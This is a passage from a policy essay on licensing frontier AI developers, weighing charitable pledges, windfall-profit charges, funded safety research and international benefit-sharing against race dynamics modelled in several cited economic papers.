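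Now suppose that every company pledges half of the prize to good causes. The companies would rather keep the money but still value the donations, which they score at 0.2 on a scale where keeping the prize is 0 and disaster is 1. Losing matters less, because the winner keeps less and part of the prize goes to something the loser also values. The score for losing falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the leader's safety rises to 0.72. A pledge of about 65 percent would make the leader choose full safety. At that level, the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.4 of the original prize to 0.87, because it would be sure to enjoy the smaller prize, whereas it would probably have lost the larger one to disaster.

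Bova and colleagues find that companies would often agree to such a pledge, and more readily when the race was more dangerous. In their main example, two companies would both give up the whole prize if they considered the donations at most about 40 percent as bad as disaster. Companies that learned their positions halfway through the race would usually still prefer having the pledge, though the leader might want to weaken it.

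These results depend on the strong assumptions that every competitor signs the pledge, the winner keeps its word, and a disaster would wipe out all the companies' gains. A licence condition would help with the first two, at least within one country, because the law would bind every developer there. But the companies must also value what happens to the money. If they regard it as completely wasted, the formula gives no increase in safety, however much they pledge. A developer might value a donation to a malaria charity it had helped to choose, but it would probably care much less about a payment to the Treasury.

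The result of a newer model holds even if companies do not value the payments, but it depends on which profits the government takes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies three laboratories that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Each has a business that it loses only in a catastrophe, and all three compete for a separate prize worth three times as much as one of those businesses. In the main scenario, they race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Limiting capability research at all three would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6 percent.

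The laboratories' choices depend on the prize's share of their total possible gain. That share starts at 50 percent, and Gan reports what happens when it is 25 or 75 percent. A government could lower it to 25 percent by taking two-thirds of the prize alone, or raise it to 75 percent by taking two-thirds of the value of the businesses alone.

| What the condition takes | Prize's share of the total | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
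|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| The same percentage of everything | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Two-thirds of the prize | 25% | 8% | 49% |
| Two-thirds of each laboratory's business | 75% | 95% | 81% |

The table helps reconcile the racing argument with the bank research. Developers become more careful if they have a valuable business to protect, and less careful if they are competing for a much larger prize. A fixed hospital duty on every developer reduces the value of the ordinary business, so it could make racing worse. A charge only on extraordinary profits, like the Windfall Clause, would fall mainly on the prize.

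The percentages describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan takes the 75 percent risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and finds that competition for the prize explains less of the danger if the starting risk is 25 percent. The model also leaves out foreign rivals. If only one of the three laboratories slowed to the pace of the common limit, the other two would slow only part of the way and the chance of catastrophe would be 57 percent. Foreign rivals would likewise slow only part of the way if a condition bound only one country's developers.

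In the model, cutting the number of laboratories from three to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent, because each has fewer rivals to beat. An expensive benefit condition that drove out a small developer might therefore slow the race, but it would also give the remaining companies more power over customers and governments. A limit on speed would slow the race without that side effect.

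### Safety research as the benefit

A developer could also meet its benefit condition by supporting safety research. In the earlier example, the developer owes the public the use of 10,000 chips for a year. The licence could reserve 2,500 of them for independent researchers who study how to find and prevent dangerous behaviour. If the researchers published their results, the public and other developers could benefit.

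*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a reason to expect this to help. It models two profit-seeking companies that each choose how fast to develop, while safety advances at its own steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading company's capabilities get ahead of safety. Both companies race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, they hold back without any government rule because either could lose all its future profits. Faster progress in safety makes this restraint easier to sustain.

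But Fudenberg and Koh also find that companies can still end up racing even when safety advances almost as fast as they can develop AI. Gan's model shows a similar limit. When safety research becomes more productive, the laboratories speed up, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk. The same happens if every laboratory must increase the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, but the laboratories put all their remaining computing power into capability research.

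Secrecy also makes restraint harder, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices. A licence could therefore require developers to tell a public body what their unreleased models can do. This information would be worth more to the public than many free chatbot accounts. The licence should count only hours beyond the safety work a developer already has to do, so that the developer can't support outside research by cutting its own.

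A permit could instead require laboratories to publish their research on making models more capable. In Gan's model, complete and immediate publication removes the race because no laboratory can get ahead. In practice, a laboratory could publish late or hold back its best findings, and foreign rivals and criminals could read what it did publish. Requiring laboratories to publish safety findings is a better choice, although some of those findings can also help build stronger models.

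### Benefits for states that adopt safety standards

Governments can also share AI's benefits to persuade other states to be careful. Dennis and colleagues suggest that sharing could make states less afraid of losing a race to develop AI, and so less willing to neglect safety to win it. Tools that protect computer networks or detect new epidemics would be among the safest benefits to share.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes that the United States offer money, monitored access to advanced models or security guarantees to states that join an agreement on safe development. It distinguishes between sharing benefits and sharing power. A country with no frontier developer might accept cheap access to American models in return for enforcing safety rules on its data centres. China would want much more in exchange for stopping its own developers, perhaps including a say in how the United States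 uses its most advanced systems.

The American government could enforce the agreement by withdrawing access from a partner that broke it. But the partner will worry that the government could also withdraw access for some other reason, and the June order showed how quickly that can happen. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that both sides could proceed in small, reversible steps and put valuable assets in escrow, where a third party holds them and pays them out if either side breaks its word. Escrow would suit money better than a model's weights, because the weights could be stolen.

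Technology shared for peaceful purposes can be used to develop weapons. In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor, which India promised to use only for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. It called the test a peaceful explosion, which shows how much the wording of such a promise matters. An AI agreement would be safer if it let recipients use a medical model on monitored servers instead of giving them the model itself.

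### Benefits that cannot buy a pass on safety

A licensing law should require a developer to pass a separate safety test, whatever public benefits it offers, rather than let a regulator combine safety and benefits into one score. If a developer needed an average of 60 out of 100, it could score 40 for safety and 90 for benefits and still pass. The Community Reinvestment Act's points system for banks works roughly like this, but a bank's weak record on local investment does not endanger the public, whereas a frontier model with weak safeguards might.

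It can help for the safety regulator to decide first, before the developer has negotiated any benefit with the government. A separate body could then agree the hospital terms, with no power to relax the safety conditions. The developer's payments should go to a public fund, and the law should set the safety regulator's budget independently of the number of licences it grants. The regulator could still hear about a generous offer, but it would have nothing to gain from it.

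A developer that withdraws a model because it has found a dangerous fault should not have to pay a penalty for missed hospital hours, since the penalty would give it a reason to keep the model running. To stop developers from using safety as an excuse to save money, this exemption should apply only if the developer also withdraws the model from paying customers and reports the fault promptly. The developer could supply the missed hours after the model returns.

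The government can also make up for some of the licence value that a benefit condition takes away. In the opening example, the hospital duty leaves the developer with $70 billion at stake. If the developer also had to deposit $30 billion of its owners' money, and would lose it after a licence-ending accident, it would again have $100 billion at stake and would spend up to $2 billion on the safety measure. Such a large deposit would keep out all but the richest developers, so a smaller one combined with a deductible profit share may be better.

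Refusing to trade safety for benefits harms patients if it makes them wait for a useful model. Legislators should weigh that harm when they set the safety standard in law, because there they can decide how much risk to accept and apply the same limit to every developer. A developer that cannot yet meet the standard for general release could apply to supply only vetted hospitals, with closer monitoring and no access to the functions that testers consider dangerous. Patients could then benefit sooner, if this narrower release also passed the safety test.
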